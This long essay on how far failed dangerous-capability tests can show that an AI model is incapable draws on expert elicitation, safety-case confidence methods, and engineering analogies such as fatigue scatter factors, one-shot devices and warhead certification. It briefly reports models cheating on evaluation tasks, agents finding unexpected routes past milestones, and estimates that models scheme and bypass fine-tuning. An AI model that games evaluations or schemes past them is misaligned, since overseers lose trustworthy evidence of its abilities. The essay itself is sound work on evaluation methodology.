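| 0.3 chance that it missed the capability | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

The lower row has a floor because missed elicitation, like any fault that affects every trial, explains a thousand failures as easily as one. If π is the prior probability that the model is capable and w is the chance that elicitation missed the capability, the floor is

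πw / (πw + 1 − π)

which here is 0.12/0.72, or 0.17. To get the floor below 0.05, the testers would have to believe that w is under 8 percent. A floor below 0.01 requires a w of about 1.5 percent, and it is hard to imagine the evidence that would justify such a figure for a new model.

The calculation also shows that the next month is better spent improving elicitation than running more attempts. After three failures, about three quarters of the remaining 21 percent comes from the possibility of missed elicitation and the rest from bad luck. If better tools and prompts had halved w to 0.15, the same three failures would have brought the probability down to 15 percent, which is lower than would be possible after any number of failures with the original set-up.

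A second team could also lower the probability. If it builds its own scaffold, has the same 0.3 chance of missing the capability, and also sees three failures, the probability falls from 0.21 to 0.09, provided the two teams' mistakes are independent. If both teams would miss the capability for the same reason, the six failures are equivalent to six runs of the first set-up, and the probability falls only to 0.17. For two teams that use the same open-source scaffold and have read the same advice on prompting, the figure is probably between 0.09 and 0.17.

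### Asking experts for the number

The figure of 0.3 has to come from somewhere. If testers just ask a colleague, they are likely to get a round number that depends on how they phrased the question. If they ask a meeting, they are likely to get the view of whoever spoke first or is most senior. Expert elicitation is a set of procedures for avoiding this. (The name is unfortunate here, because it has nothing to do with eliciting a model's capabilities.)

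The Sheffield elicitation framework, which the statisticians Anthony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley developed, is for a small group of experts and a facilitator. It works roughly like this:

1. The facilitator defines the quantity exactly and gives all the experts the same file of evidence.
2. Each expert privately writes down the lowest and highest plausible values, then a median, then the quartiles. Starting with the extremes makes it harder to settle on a favourite number and draw a narrow range around it.
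3. The facilitator turns each expert's answers into a probability curve and shows everyone all the curves. The experts explain why they differ.
4. The group agrees on one curve. It should represent what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion, so nobody has to give up their own opinion.
5. The facilitator reads out what the curve implies, such as "you think there is a one in ten chance that this is above 0.6", and the group corrects it if that sounds wrong.

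Asking the experts "If we tested 100 capable models with this much effort, how many would fail every trial because of our set-up?" is better than asking "How good was our elicitation?", which has no numerical answer. They can compare this hypothetical with earlier cases in which a model failed, then succeeded when someone retested it.

The group's curve for w may be wide, perhaps from 0.05 to 0.7 with an average of 0.3. The calculation above depends only on the average, because the probability of the observed failures is linear in w. The width is still worth reporting because it shows how far the answer might move if someone investigated the elicitation properly.

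Roger Cooke's method, known as the classical model, does not ask the experts to agree. It tests them. Along with the real questions, the experts answer perhaps ten test questions to which the analyst knows the answer and they don't. For each one they give a value that they think the truth has a 5 percent chance of falling below, a median, and a value that it has a 95 percent chance of falling below. Well-calibrated experts should find that the truth usually lands in the two middle ranges and only rarely outside them. Here are two invented experts after ten test questions:

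| | Truth below the 5% value | Between 5% and 50% | Between 50% and 95% | Above the 95% value | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected on average | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | |
| Careful expert | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Overconfident expert | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0.002 |

The calibration score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. Cooke multiplies it by a second score that rewards narrow ranges, since an expert could otherwise do well by giving very wide ones. The product is the expert's weight. Even if the overconfident expert scores twice as high for narrowness, they get less than half a percent of the total weight. Analysts often give no weight to experts below a minimum calibration score.

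For AI capabilities, experts could be tested with questions about older models whose results they have not seen, such as in how many of ten attempts a particular model completed a cyber range. It is less clear that experts who answer those questions well would also be good at judging what a new model's testers have missed.

Delphi is an older method in which the experts usually don't meet. Each expert gives an estimate anonymously, an organiser sends everyone a summary of the estimates and the reasons for them, and the experts may then revise their answers. This repeats until the answers settle or the planned rounds are finished. Anonymity removes the pressure to agree with the most senior person, but experts can still feel pressure to move towards the average.

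Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried Delphi with language models instead of people. They ran 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and gave them 40 job descriptions such as "Economist - Macroeconomics". Each copy gave a probability. If the standard deviation of the answers was 10 percentage points or more, a program sent all the copies a summary and the individual answers and asked again, for up to five rounds. The final figure was an average that gave the most weight to the copies whose answers changed least between rounds. Unlike Cooke's approach, this rewards experts for sticking to their answers, whether or not they are right.

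### How good are the experts?

A forecaster is well calibrated if events they give a 70 percent chance happen about 70 percent of the time. Cooke and his colleagues have collected answers to test questions from dozens of expert panels in fields such as volcanology and nuclear safety, and most of the experts are poorly calibrated, with the truth falling outside their 90 percent ranges far more often than one time in ten. Giving more weight to the experts who do better on the test questions is meant to deal with this. Robert Clemen objected in 2008 that the advantage of this method over a plain average shrinks on questions that the analyst did not use to set the weights. Abigail Colson and Cooke later checked this across 33 studies and found that the advantage remained in most of them.

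Forecasters have a worse record on AI, where they have tended to underestimate progress. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, subject experts gave an 8.6 percent chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record in earlier forecasting competitions, gave it 2.3 percent. It happened in July 2025. Both groups also underestimated progress on three standard AI benchmarks. In a later survey by the same institute, most biosecurity experts did not expect AI to match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test until after 2030, but the institute's work with the testing organisation SecureBio suggested that a model had already done so by April 2025.

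Four or five surprises are not many, and they are related, because anyone who underestimated AI progress in general would have got all of them wrong. They also concern benchmark scores, which are much easier to forecast and check than harm. Still, they suggest that testers should be wary of a low prior based on a general feeling that models can't do this sort of thing yet. In the worked example, raising the prior from 0.4 to 0.6 raises the probability after three failures from 0.21 to 0.37.

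People become well calibrated when they get quick and frequent feedback, as weather forecasters do. Someone who judges the chance that elicitation missed a capability may never find out whether they were right, because a missed capability looks the same as an absent one unless someone tries harder to elicit it. Experts could improve these judgements by retesting a sample of older models with much more effort and counting how often the original verdict changes. They would then at least know how common such misses have been.

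Barrett, Fox and colleagues tested their panel of language models on 100 yes/no questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting site, all posted after the model's training data ended. The panel was better calibrated on these questions than the site's human forecasters, but its probabilities were also less extreme. A forecaster who gives every question the same average probability can be perfectly calibrated and still be useless. The researchers then asked the panel about specific doubts in a safety argument on cyber misuse. It gave a 71 percent chance that cyber risks may outpace monitoring and a 19 percent chance that models scheme and bypass fine-tuning. Over ten repetitions, the standard deviation of each figure was only 4 to 7 percentage points.

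Barrett, Fox and colleagues see this consistency as a benefit because such human judgements are hard to reproduce. But fifty copies of one model were trained on the same data and presumably share many blind spots, so their agreement is hardly evidence that they are right. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), which Barrett wrote with a different group, raises a broader worry that AI-generated safety documents can look coherent even when nobody understands the argument in them. A probability from an automated panel has the same weakness unless someone reads the reasons for it and can defend them.

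### From single judgements to a whole safety case

A decision to release a model depends on many such judgements. A safety case combines them in a structured argument for a claim such as "deploying this system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". This claim rests on narrower claims, which rest on evidence such as test results. An inability case is the kind that relies most on capability tests the model has failed, because its claim is that the model could not cause the harm even if someone wanted it to.

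Barrett, Fox and colleagues applied a method called Assurance 2.0, by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, to a published template for an inability case about cyberattacks. The method has three stages. First, the developer builds the positive argument and checks that each step follows from the ones below it. Second, people look for defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a claim, the evidence for it, or the step from the evidence to the claim. One example from the template is that evaluators under pressure may choose biased tasks. The developer has to answer each defeater or change the argument. Third, any minor doubts that remain go on a list, and someone has to assess the risk they pose and explicitly accept it.

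Assurance 2.0 also calls for measuring how much each piece of evidence contributes, since a claim may be probable mainly because everyone already believed it. One measure, named after the philosopher Ellery Eells, is the probability of the claim after the evidence minus its probability before. In the worked example, with the doubt about elicitation included, three failures raise the probability that the model is incapable from 0.60 to 0.79, a gain of 0.19. For someone who started at 0.95, the same failures raise it to 0.98, a gain of only 0.03. This person ends up more confident, but almost none of that confidence comes from the test. The likelihood ratio is the same for both people, about 2.6 in favour of incapability, so it describes the test itself better. Assurance 2.0 does not specify how large any of these measures has to be.

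If the developer wants a single figure for the main claim, it has to combine the probabilities of the supporting claims. In an example from Barrett, Fox and colleagues, one such claim is that the company would detect a new kind of attack and take its AI system offline within seven days. This requires three things to go right, to which they assigned illustrative probabilities of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8. If the three are independent and nothing else can go wrong, the claim has a probability of 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.8 ≈ 0.43. If they may depend on each other in any way, the safe course is to add the probabilities of failure and subtract the total from 1, which gives a probability of at least 1 − (0.4 + 0.1 + 0.2) = 0.30.

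That fragment has seven components, counting the assumptions that link its claims. Barrett, Fox and colleagues found that 95 percent confidence overall would require about 99.3 percent confidence in each component, whichever method they used to combine them. They doubt that anyone could justify that much confidence in claims about the future, such as whether executives would really shut down a profitable product. If a larger argument had 350 independent components that all had to hold, 99.3 percent confidence in each would give 9 percent confidence in the whole, and reaching 95 percent would require 99.985 percent in each.

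Taken literally, this implies, probably too pessimistically, that hardly any large safety case deserves confidence. Real doubts overlap, so adding them counts some several times, and a good argument has more than one line of support for its most important claims. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves advise against reading much into the absolute values and recommend using the figures for comparison, for instance to see which version of an argument is stronger or where more work would help most.

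### Whether to state a number at all

Most practitioners are sceptical of numerical confidence methods. Barrett, Fox and colleagues cite interviews with 19 people who work on safety cases, of whom 13 had a negative opinion of these methods, one had a positive opinion, and the rest had none or were unclear. Many of the sceptics doubted that a single number could capture the content of a piece of evidence, or that the results would be trustworthy. The one supporter had used Bayesian networks and found that experts could give useful probabilities. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway had earlier reviewed the published methods. They found that some can give implausible results, and that the inventors usually illustrated their methods with examples instead of testing whether they worked.

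Another objection is the effort required. *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases* (Diemert and Weber, 2026) estimated that three methods would take 13, 14 and 26 hours for an argument with about 350 nodes, a typical size for published cases. These times seem modest next to the cost of the tests, but they assume that each judgement about evidence takes five minutes on average. The 13-hour estimate includes 11 hours for 132 such judgements. If each took an hour, the total would be about 134 hours, and a proper expert workshop on a question like w can easily take a day. A developer could reasonably save the full procedure for the few judgements that affect the conclusion most.

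The alternatives keep some structure but do not produce a single probability. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) contrasts numerical methods with qualitative ones, in which a defeater either refutes a claim or leaves it untouched. Two of the three methods that Diemert and Weber compared fall partly in between. In one, based on Dempster–Shafer theory, the assessor rates, for each piece of evidence, how acceptable the claim is and how firmly they hold that opinion. The two ratings distinguish an assessor with good evidence on both sides from one with no evidence, although both might say "50 percent". The other method, *Certus*, uses nine verbal levels from "reject" to "certain".

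*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and others, 2026) states confidence in words rather than numbers. It reviews Google DeepMind's argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the abilities it would need to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims. For each claim, the reviewers asked whether the test results were more likely if the claim was true than if it was false. A likelihood ratio expresses this comparison as a number, but the reviewers gave their answer as one of five grades: strong confirmation, moderate confirmation, weak confirmation, mixed or neutral, and disconfirmation.

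They found moderate confirmation that the model did not reliably show the abilities on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weak confirmation that it lacked them in the form that would matter in deployment. The second grade is lower because the tasks may not resemble the threat. A percentage score on the tasks would not have shown that doubt.

The reviewers gave three reasons for not publishing numbers. The probabilities they would have needed were highly subjective, the pieces of evidence overlapped, and the real disagreement was about whether the tests measured the right thing, which more exact arithmetic would not settle. The two people who did the grading found that it forced them to examine the evidence from several angles, but that the resulting grades "were not directly useful". They did not grade their confidence in the case as a whole because it still contained unanswered defeaters, and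 they saw little point in measuring confidence in an argument with known gaps.

But a verbal label like "weak confirmation" can mean a likelihood ratio of 1.2 to one reader and 5 to another, and nobody can combine it with a prior or compare it with a limit. It also can't be shown to be wrong, so the people who use it never learn how well calibrated they are.

A range of probabilities is a reasonable compromise. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as common advice in risk science, where an assessor might say that the chance of an event is between 25 and 50 percent. This means the assessor judges the event to be at least as likely as getting two heads in two coin tosses and no more likely than getting heads in one. The assessor then grades the knowledge behind the range as strong, moderate or weak and lists the assumptions.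 Because the grade describes the knowledge, even a careful assessment of thin data would be graded weak.

In the worked example, suppose the experts can agree only that the prior is between 0.2 and 0.6 and that the chance of missed elicitation is between 0.1 and 0.5. After three failures, the probability that the model is capable is between 5 and 46 percent. Varying the prior alone gives a range of 9 to 37 percent, and varying the chance of missed elicitation alone gives 12 to 27 percent, so the prior accounts for more of the spread. The testers could narrow the range by finding better evidence about earlier models, but a fourth failure would leave it at roughly 4 to 44 percent.

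## How do engineers draw conclusions from one physical test or none, and does that work for AI models?

Engineers sometimes certify things after one test, or even none, but they can usually draw on a long record of similar things. There are few earlier cases to help someone judge what the testers of a new AI model may have missed. Engineers' methods for aircraft structures, single-use devices and nuclear warheads each depend on a different kind of prior knowledge, and AI testers have some of that knowledge.

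### One airframe and a scatter factor

Metal that bends repeatedly eventually cracks, a process called fatigue. To find out how long an airframe (an aircraft's structure) will last, engineers put one in a rig, load it as gusts, manoeuvres and landings would, and count the simulated flight hours until they find a crack. Airframes are too expensive to test in large numbers, but those built to the same design crack at different times, so others in the fleet may crack much sooner than the tested one.

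The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) explains how to allow for this in its guidance for small aircraft, *Fatigue, Fail-Safe, and Damage Tolerance Evaluation of Metallic Structure* (2005). Engineers divide the test result by a scatter factor:

safe life = mean test life / scatter factor

The safe life is the point at which the operator has to retire or replace the structure. Fatigue lives follow a lognormal distribution, which means that their logarithms follow the bell-shaped normal distribution. Let σ be the standard deviation of the logarithm (to base 10) of the life. The average log life of n tested specimens has variance σ²/n, and the log life of one aircraft in service has variance σ², so the difference between them has variance σ²(1 + 1/n). The FAA wants a 99.9777 percent chance that a component reaches its safe life without a detectable crack, which corresponds to 3.511 standard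 deviations. The scatter factor is therefore

10^(3.511 × σ × √(1 + 1/n))

For aluminium structures, σ is 0.14. With one specimen, the exponent is 3.511 × 0.14 × 1.414 = 0.695, and the factor is 4.96. If the test airframe cracks after 100,000 hours, the safe life is about 20,200 hours. More tests would help little. The factor is 4.00 for two specimens and 3.70 for three, and even an unlimited number would reduce it only to 3.10, because an individual aircraft can still be worse than average.

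The method works because engineers know σ before they start. Suppose the left and right wings, which generally count as two specimens, crack after 100,000 and 200,000 hours. The FAA averages the logarithms of those times, which gives a mean life of 141,421 hours and a safe life of about 35,400 hours. If the engineers had to estimate σ from those two results, the same guarantee would require a scatter factor of about 10^372, and the safe life would be effectively zero.

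The value of σ comes from past tests. *Development of a Scatter Factor Applicable to Aircraft Fatigue Life* (1966) reviewed numerous results and found that lives were lognormal with a roughly constant spread. The spread depends on the metal, though, and a modest difference in σ has a large effect on the scatter factor:

| Material | σ | Scatter factor for one specimen |
|---|---|---|
| Aluminium alloys | 0.14 | 5.0 |
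| Steels of moderate strength | 0.17 | 7.0 |
| Titanium alloys | 0.20 | 9.8 |
| High-strength steels | 0.25 | 17.4 |

To use this method on an AI model, testers would need to measure a quantity instead of recording a yes or no, such as the number of tokens an agent uses before it first succeeds. Suppose a team's agent takes over a simulated network after 100 million tokens, and that independent teams' results on earlier models had a σ of 0.5 (both figures are invented). For 95 percent assurance (1.645 standard deviations), the factor is 10^(1.645 × 0.5 × 1.414), or 14.6. There would be a 95 percent chance that another team needs at least 6.9 million tokens (100 million divided by 14.6).

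This also works for a trial that fails. The FAA lets a manufacturer stop a fatigue test before any crack appears and use the hours reached, since the true life must be longer. An agent that spends 100 million tokens without succeeding would likewise have needed more than that, so 6.9 million is still a valid limit. A single failure can therefore support a useful figure, but only if someone has measured the spread on comparable models and tasks.

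The calculation also assumes that the attacker resembles the teams that supplied σ. Aircraft engineers face a milder form of this problem because some owners fly harder than others. A 1 percent increase in stress can shorten fatigue life by more than 5 percent, so the FAA's load tables add 1.5 standard deviations to the average measured frequency of loads. Some manufacturers also list uses, such as pipeline patrol, that require the owner to request a new evaluation. But the loads from weather and flying are not chosen to break the wing, whereas an attacker chooses tools, tasks and budget in order to succeed, so an allowance based on ordinary variation among testers could be far too small.

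AI testers could copy the FAA's practice of using larger factors for less direct evidence. The factor is 3.70 for tests of three full-scale aluminium specimens, but 5.55 for three tests of a component, because a component test leaves out much of the surrounding structure. It is at least 8 for a calculation based on standard fatigue data. Similarly, a capability test on an undefended simulated network should have a larger allowance than a test on a real one. But satisfactory service experience supports the FAA's factor of 8, and AI testers have no such record to help them choose theirs.

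A manufacturer may skip a fatigue test by showing that a wing is equivalent to one with long and satisfactory service. The structure, stress levels, materials, stress concentrations and expected use must all match. METR argued similarly when it used benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art. Engineers know which properties of an aircraft matter for fatigue, but it is much less clear which properties of two AI models would have to match before a test of one could replace a test of the other.

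### Devices that work only once

An airbag is a one-shot device, which *Robust Estimators and Test-Statistics for One-Shot Device Testing Under the Exponential Distribution* (2017) defines as one that can be used only once, after which it is destroyed or needs rebuilding. A manufacturer therefore cannot test an airbag and then sell it. *Robust estimation based on one-shot device test data under log-normal lifetimes* (2022) gives munitions, heat detectors and antigen tests as other examples. The tester learns only whether the device worked, just as a pass/fail test of an AI capability shows only whether the model passed.

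The usual approach is to test n devices and require all of them to work. The calculation is the one for a run of failed AI trials (and for the rule of three), with a device's probability of working, its reliability R, in place of 1 − p. For a desired confidence C, it gives the sample size in ASTM's *Standard Guide for Reliability Demonstration Testing* (2021), a guide from an international standards body:

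n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

To demonstrate 95 percent reliability with 95 percent confidence, engineers must test 59 devices without a failure. Demonstrating 99 percent reliability with the same confidence takes 299. One working airbag demonstrates 95 percent reliability with only 5 percent confidence, and engineers have no statistical method that makes a single yes/no result more informative.

A manufacturer with a production lot destroys a sample of the devices and applies the result to the rest. The defence manual chapter *Reliability Demonstration* explains that the decision applies to the population the sample represents, including future production. This works if the units are interchangeable, which in the ASTM formula means that each has the same probability of working, independently of the others. A random sample from a stable production line comes close to meeting this condition.

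Copies of an AI model are even more alike than airbags from one line, so testers don't need to worry about getting an unusually good copy. But the prompts, tools, budgets and users vary. To apply a result to real use as an airbag maker does, testers would have to draw these at random from the ones attackers will use, and nobody has a list of those. Fifty-nine failures with one team's scaffold are a sample only of that team's runs. Testers also can't treat the next model as part of the same lot, as an airbag maker usually can with next month's airbags.

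A plan that allows no misfires also rejects many good products. With 59 devices, a lot with 98.8 percent reliability has only an even chance of being accepted, although its misfire rate is less than a quarter of the permitted rate. Similarly, if a developer has to show that p is below 0.05 by 59 failures in a row, a model with a p of 0.012 will succeed at least once, and so fail the test, about half the time. ASTM's remedy is a larger test that allows a few bad results. At the same confidence and reliability, engineers may accept one misfire in 93 devices or two in 124. The corresponding plans for capability trials would allow one success in 93 attempts or two in 124.

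Engineers sometimes rely mainly on the record of similar devices. *One-shot Devices*, a page in a manual from the software company PTC, lists the reliability of one kind of gas generator as 99.88 percent, with 95 percent confidence limits of 99.85 and 99.90. An interval that narrow requires tens of thousands of firings. An engineer who successfully fires one new generator of this kind has good reason to trust the rest, almost entirely because of that record.

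Testing components instead of whole devices is another way to save money, and here engineers have an advantage that is easy to miss. Suppose an airbag needs three parts to work, and that engineers test 59 of each part separately without a misfire. If the parts are independent, the 95 percent lower limit on the reliability of the whole is 95.05 percent, exactly as if they had tested 59 complete airbags. If faults in the parts may be related in any way, the limit falls only to 94.97 percent. This is because the whole can misfire no more often than the sum of the parts' misfire rates, and for small rates the sum is almost the same as the independent result. (The engineers still have to check that the parts work together.)

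For AI milestones, the result depends heavily on whether the steps are assumed to be independent. The four sets of ten failures on "Implement paper" gave an upper limit on the chance of success of 1 in 16,600 with that assumption and 1 in 11 without it. Pooling the results of component tests is much safer for airbags than for attacks. Related faults tend to fall on the same airbag, which makes it less likely that any given airbag has a part that misfires. An AI tester is worried about every step of an attack succeeding, and related successes make that more likely.

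Engineers can also make a test harsher than normal use. ASTM mentions raising the voltage, load or temperature to produce a result sooner. The equivalent for an AI model is to make the task easier, for instance by supplying some of the information that the agent would have to find. If the model then fails ten times in a row, its p on the easier version is at most 0.26, at 95 percent confidence. If the easier version is two units easier on the scale of ability and difficulty described earlier, the odds of success on the full task are lower by a factor of e², or 7.4. This lowers the upper limit on p for the full task to 0.045, about what 59 failures on the full task would give.

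This would avoid a lot of testing, but only if the help makes the task two units easier. If it makes the task only one unit easier, the limit is 0.11. Engineers can measure how a metal's life changes with stress by testing many small specimens. If an AI model always fails, testers have no successes to show how much the help eased the task, so they would have to measure the effect on other models and assume that this one responds in the same way.

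### Certifying warheads without exploding them

The United States last carried out a nuclear test explosion on 23 September 1992, according to TASS's *US still has no technical need for explosive nuclear testing*, a May 2026 report by the Russian state news agency. That month the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, told a Senate committee that the heads of the weapons laboratories and the commander of the nuclear forces had again certified the stockpile from non-explosive tests. A colleague put the number of such tests at more than a thousand a year. (President Trump issued a directive on resuming nuclear testing in October 2025, but the administration had not specified whether it would include explosions.)

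Since 2001 the laboratories have used a method called quantification of margins and uncertainties (QMU). Eardley (2005), who led a study by the JASON group of scientific advisers, describes it as a formal way to assess the reliability of complex systems, which the laboratories needed because they could no longer check performance directly. QMU divides an explosion into stages and defines gates, conditions that must hold for the weapon to work. For example, a warhead's first stage, the primary, must release enough energy to set off the second.

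Let V be the best estimate of the energy that the primary releases at the low end of its operating range, and T the best estimate of the minimum that the second stage needs. The margin M is V − T. The true energy might be lower than V by up to U₁, and the true minimum might be higher than T by up to U₂. The total uncertainty U is U₁ + U₂, and the confidence ratio is

M / U = (V − T) / (U₁ + U₂)

If V is 10 units of energy, T is 6, U₁ is 1.5 and U₂ is 1, then M is 4, U is 2.5 and the ratio M/U is 1.6. A ratio above 1 means the lowest credible energy (8.5 here) is more than the highest credible minimum (7). The laboratories want the ratio to be well above 1 because U itself is uncertain.

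The National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, reviewed the method in 2009. Its report, *Use of the QMU Methodology*, calls QMU "a sound and valuable framework". QMU helps laboratories allocate money and monitor ageing weapons. For instance, they can calculate how M/U changes as a warhead's gas bottle ages, so they know when to replace it. But the reviewers also had serious criticisms.

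One problem was that the laboratories had no common definition of U. Some might mean one standard deviation and others two. In the example above, the ratio is 1.6 under either definition, but the chance that the primary falls short is very different. If both errors are normally distributed and independent, that chance is about 1 in 75 when U₁ and U₂ are each one standard deviation, and about 1 in 220,000 when they are each two.

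The reviewers were also concerned about the computer codes that supply M and much of U. The codes left out some physical processes and modelled others only crudely. Four adjustable parameters, which the laboratories call knobs, stood in for processes that nobody understood in detail, and users set them to match data from old underground tests. Matching those tests does not show how accurate the code will be for an untested case. The reviewers saw no way to judge how closely a new case resembles the old ones without relying heavily on experts. At Sandia, one of the three laboratories, a senior manager told the National Academies that quantifying uncertainty was still only a goal.

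Certification without explosions therefore still relies on past nuclear tests. The US has conducted 1,030 of them since 1945, according to TASS, and the codes draw on the results. A model based on known physical laws, with a few poorly understood parts adjusted to fit, connects those results to today's warheads.

For an AI model, the corresponding safety margin is how far the model's ability falls short of the difficulty of a dangerous task. METR's time horizons can illustrate this. Suppose that an attack would take an expert 160 hours, give or take a factor of two. METR's usual scoring rule puts the 50 percent time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, with an upper limit of 40 hours. Measured in doublings of task length, the margin is 3.8 and the uncertainty is 2.8 (1.8 for the horizon plus 1 for the task). M/U is then about 1.35, which seems reassuring.

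But if testers discard the runs in which the model cheated, the horizon is 71 hours and its upper limit is 11,400 hours. The margin shrinks to 1.2 doublings, the uncertainty grows to 8.3, and M/U is 0.14. Even the more favourable figure concerns a 50 percent success rate, so it shows only that the model would fail this attack more often than not. To show that p is below 0.05, testers would need to know how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and whether a 160-hour attack is like a software task of the same length. Those relations are patterns in past results, and no established theory explains why they should hold for a new model or a new kind of task, whereas physics explains why more energy from the primary helps to set off the second stage.

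AI testers using QMU would have one advantage over warhead designers. A warhead has to clear every gate to work, so its designers need an adequate margin at all of them. An attack also has to clear every gate, so testers who want to show that a model cannot carry it out need only one gate that is clearly beyond the model. They could concentrate on the hardest gate, but they would still have to show that the attack cannot avoid it, and agents have found other routes in tests with known milestones.

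### What copies, logs and resets are worth

Much of the scatter factor accounts for differences between individual airframes. Copies of an AI model are identical, so the result of a trial applies to every copy under the same conditions.

However, identical copies share any weakness that the testers missed. The National Research Council illustrates this with two imaginary stockpiles. In one, 10 percent of the devices will not work because of loose manufacturing. In the other, all the devices are alike, and there is a 10 percent chance that none of them will work. Using two devices instead of one raises the chance that at least one works from 90 to 99 percent with the first stockpile, but leaves it at 90 percent with the second.

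Suppose testers of a dangerous capability estimate that an attacker has a 10 percent chance of success at the first attempt. If they mean that each independent attempt succeeds with a probability p of 0.1, an attacker with 50 attempts has a 99.5 percent chance of at least one success. If they mean that there is a 10 percent chance that the model can always do the task, and that otherwise it never can, the attacker's chance is still 10 percent after 50 attempts. But if the model can always do it, all users have that ability at once. Readers of a report that gives only "10 percent" cannot tell which case applies. Uncertainty about whether the model can always or never do the task is also much easier to resolve, because one properly elicited trial is enough, whereas with a p of 0.1, ten trials would all fail 35 percent of the time.

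AI testers also get unusually complete records. An agent's log can contain every command it gave and every reply it received. In contrast, nobody can directly observe the steps of a nuclear explosion, and fatigue engineers often take a structure apart after a test to look for cracks they didn't predict. But the log covers only that run, so it cannot replace a model of what the same agent would do with different tools or a better prompt.

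Perhaps the greatest advantage of testing AI models is that testers can save an agent's state and restart from it as often as they like, whereas aircraft engineers cannot return a cracked wing to its condition at 50,000 hours. Testers can also keep old models and retest them unchanged when elicitation improves, which engineers cannot do with airframes from the 1960s.

AI testers could use this to build the record they lack. Several teams could independently attempt the same tasks with the same older models, and the spread of their results would give a σ for elicitation. With about 20 results, the estimate of σ would typically be off by 16 percent. In the earlier example, a σ of 0.5 gave a factor of 14.6. An error of that size would put the factor between about 9 and 22, which is imprecise but still usable.

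A more serious difficulty is that the population of AI models keeps changing. The value of 0.14 for aluminium applies to a new aircraft because it is made of the same kind of metal and cracks in the same way. A new AI model may come from a different training method, and the best tools for drawing out its abilities may not exist until months after the test. The spread among older models would then be too small for the new one, and testers could discover this only by testing again later with the better tools.

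## How is software judged when failure is too rare to test for, and does that work for AI models?

Every copy of a program is the same, and programs don't wear out, whereas airframes crack at different times and airbags vary from lot to lot. If a program malfunctions without a hardware fault, the cause is a design mistake that was there from the first day. In this respect, AI models are much more like programs than like airframes.

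The usual reason for assigning a program a probability of malfunction is that nobody knows beforehand which inputs will trigger a mistake or when those inputs will arrive. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, recall that some software experts once rejected the idea because a program does the same thing whenever exactly the same circumstances recur. If each input triggers a malfunction with probability p, the chance of at least one malfunction in n inputs is 1 − (1 − p)^n, the same formula as for an AI model's successes in n trials. A malfunction corresponds to a model's success at a dangerous task because both are the rare and unwanted event.

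### A million years of testing

A common requirement for civil aircraft is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, point out that this is not excessive, because even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. They ask whether anyone could show that a program meets the requirement.

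In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, also from 1993, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculate how long it would take to test software against a limit of one malfunction per billion ten-hour flights. A program that just meets this limit runs for an average of 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, between malfunctions. With 10,000 copies running at once, testers would wait an average of 114 years for one malfunction, which would give a very poor estimate of the rate. By the rule of three, a test without any malfunctions would have to run three times as long to demonstrate the limit with 95 percent confidence.

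Faster testing helps only systems that receive inputs infrequently. A flight-control program receives ten or more inputs a second, so a test at normal speed takes as long as the flying it represents. If a system received one input an hour and testers could check each in a tenth of a second, the million years of testing would shrink to about 32 years. Butler and Finelli warn, however, that systems with less frequent inputs usually take longer to process each one.

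Fixing bugs improves a program but makes the remaining bugs harder to find. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli reanalysed, a program malfunctioned on 98 percent of inputs after one fix and on 0.08 percent after six. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the aircraft limit, and the last of these would take about 340,000 years to appear. Later bugs take longer to find, according to Littlewood and Strigini, because the bugs that cause trouble most often tend to appear first. In data from some large systems, about a third of the bugs each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

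Another idea is to have three teams write the program separately and let the three versions vote. The system then malfunctions only if at least two versions are wrong on the same input. If each is wrong on one input in a million, independently of the others, two will be wrong together on about three inputs in a trillion. But programs written by separate teams tend to fail on the same inputs, partly because some inputs are harder to handle than others. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of a program each processed a million inputs, and their errors coincided much more often than independent errors would have. A weaker dependence could go undetected in any feasible test. If two versions erred together once in 10 million hours, a 100-year test would have a 92 percent chance of never showing it.

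### An even chance of lasting as long again

Suppose a program has run for t₀ hours without a malfunction. How long will it continue? Littlewood and Strigini assume that malfunctions occur at random at a constant but unknown rate λ, so that the chance of none in the next t hours is e^(−λt). They begin with an assessor who has no opinion about λ and treats all rates as equally likely. After t₀ hours without trouble, Bayes' theorem turns this flat prior into the density t₀e^(−λt₀). Averaging the chance of surviving another t hours over this density gives

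∫₀^∞ e^(−λt) × t₀e^(−λt₀) dλ = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

For t = t₀ this is one half. A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000, a 10 percent chance of running for another 9,000, and a 0.1 percent chance of running for another million. For an even chance of a billion hours without failure, the assessor must already have seen a billion. Similarly, with counts of trials, a long run of failures left nearly an even chance of at least one success in an equally long run.

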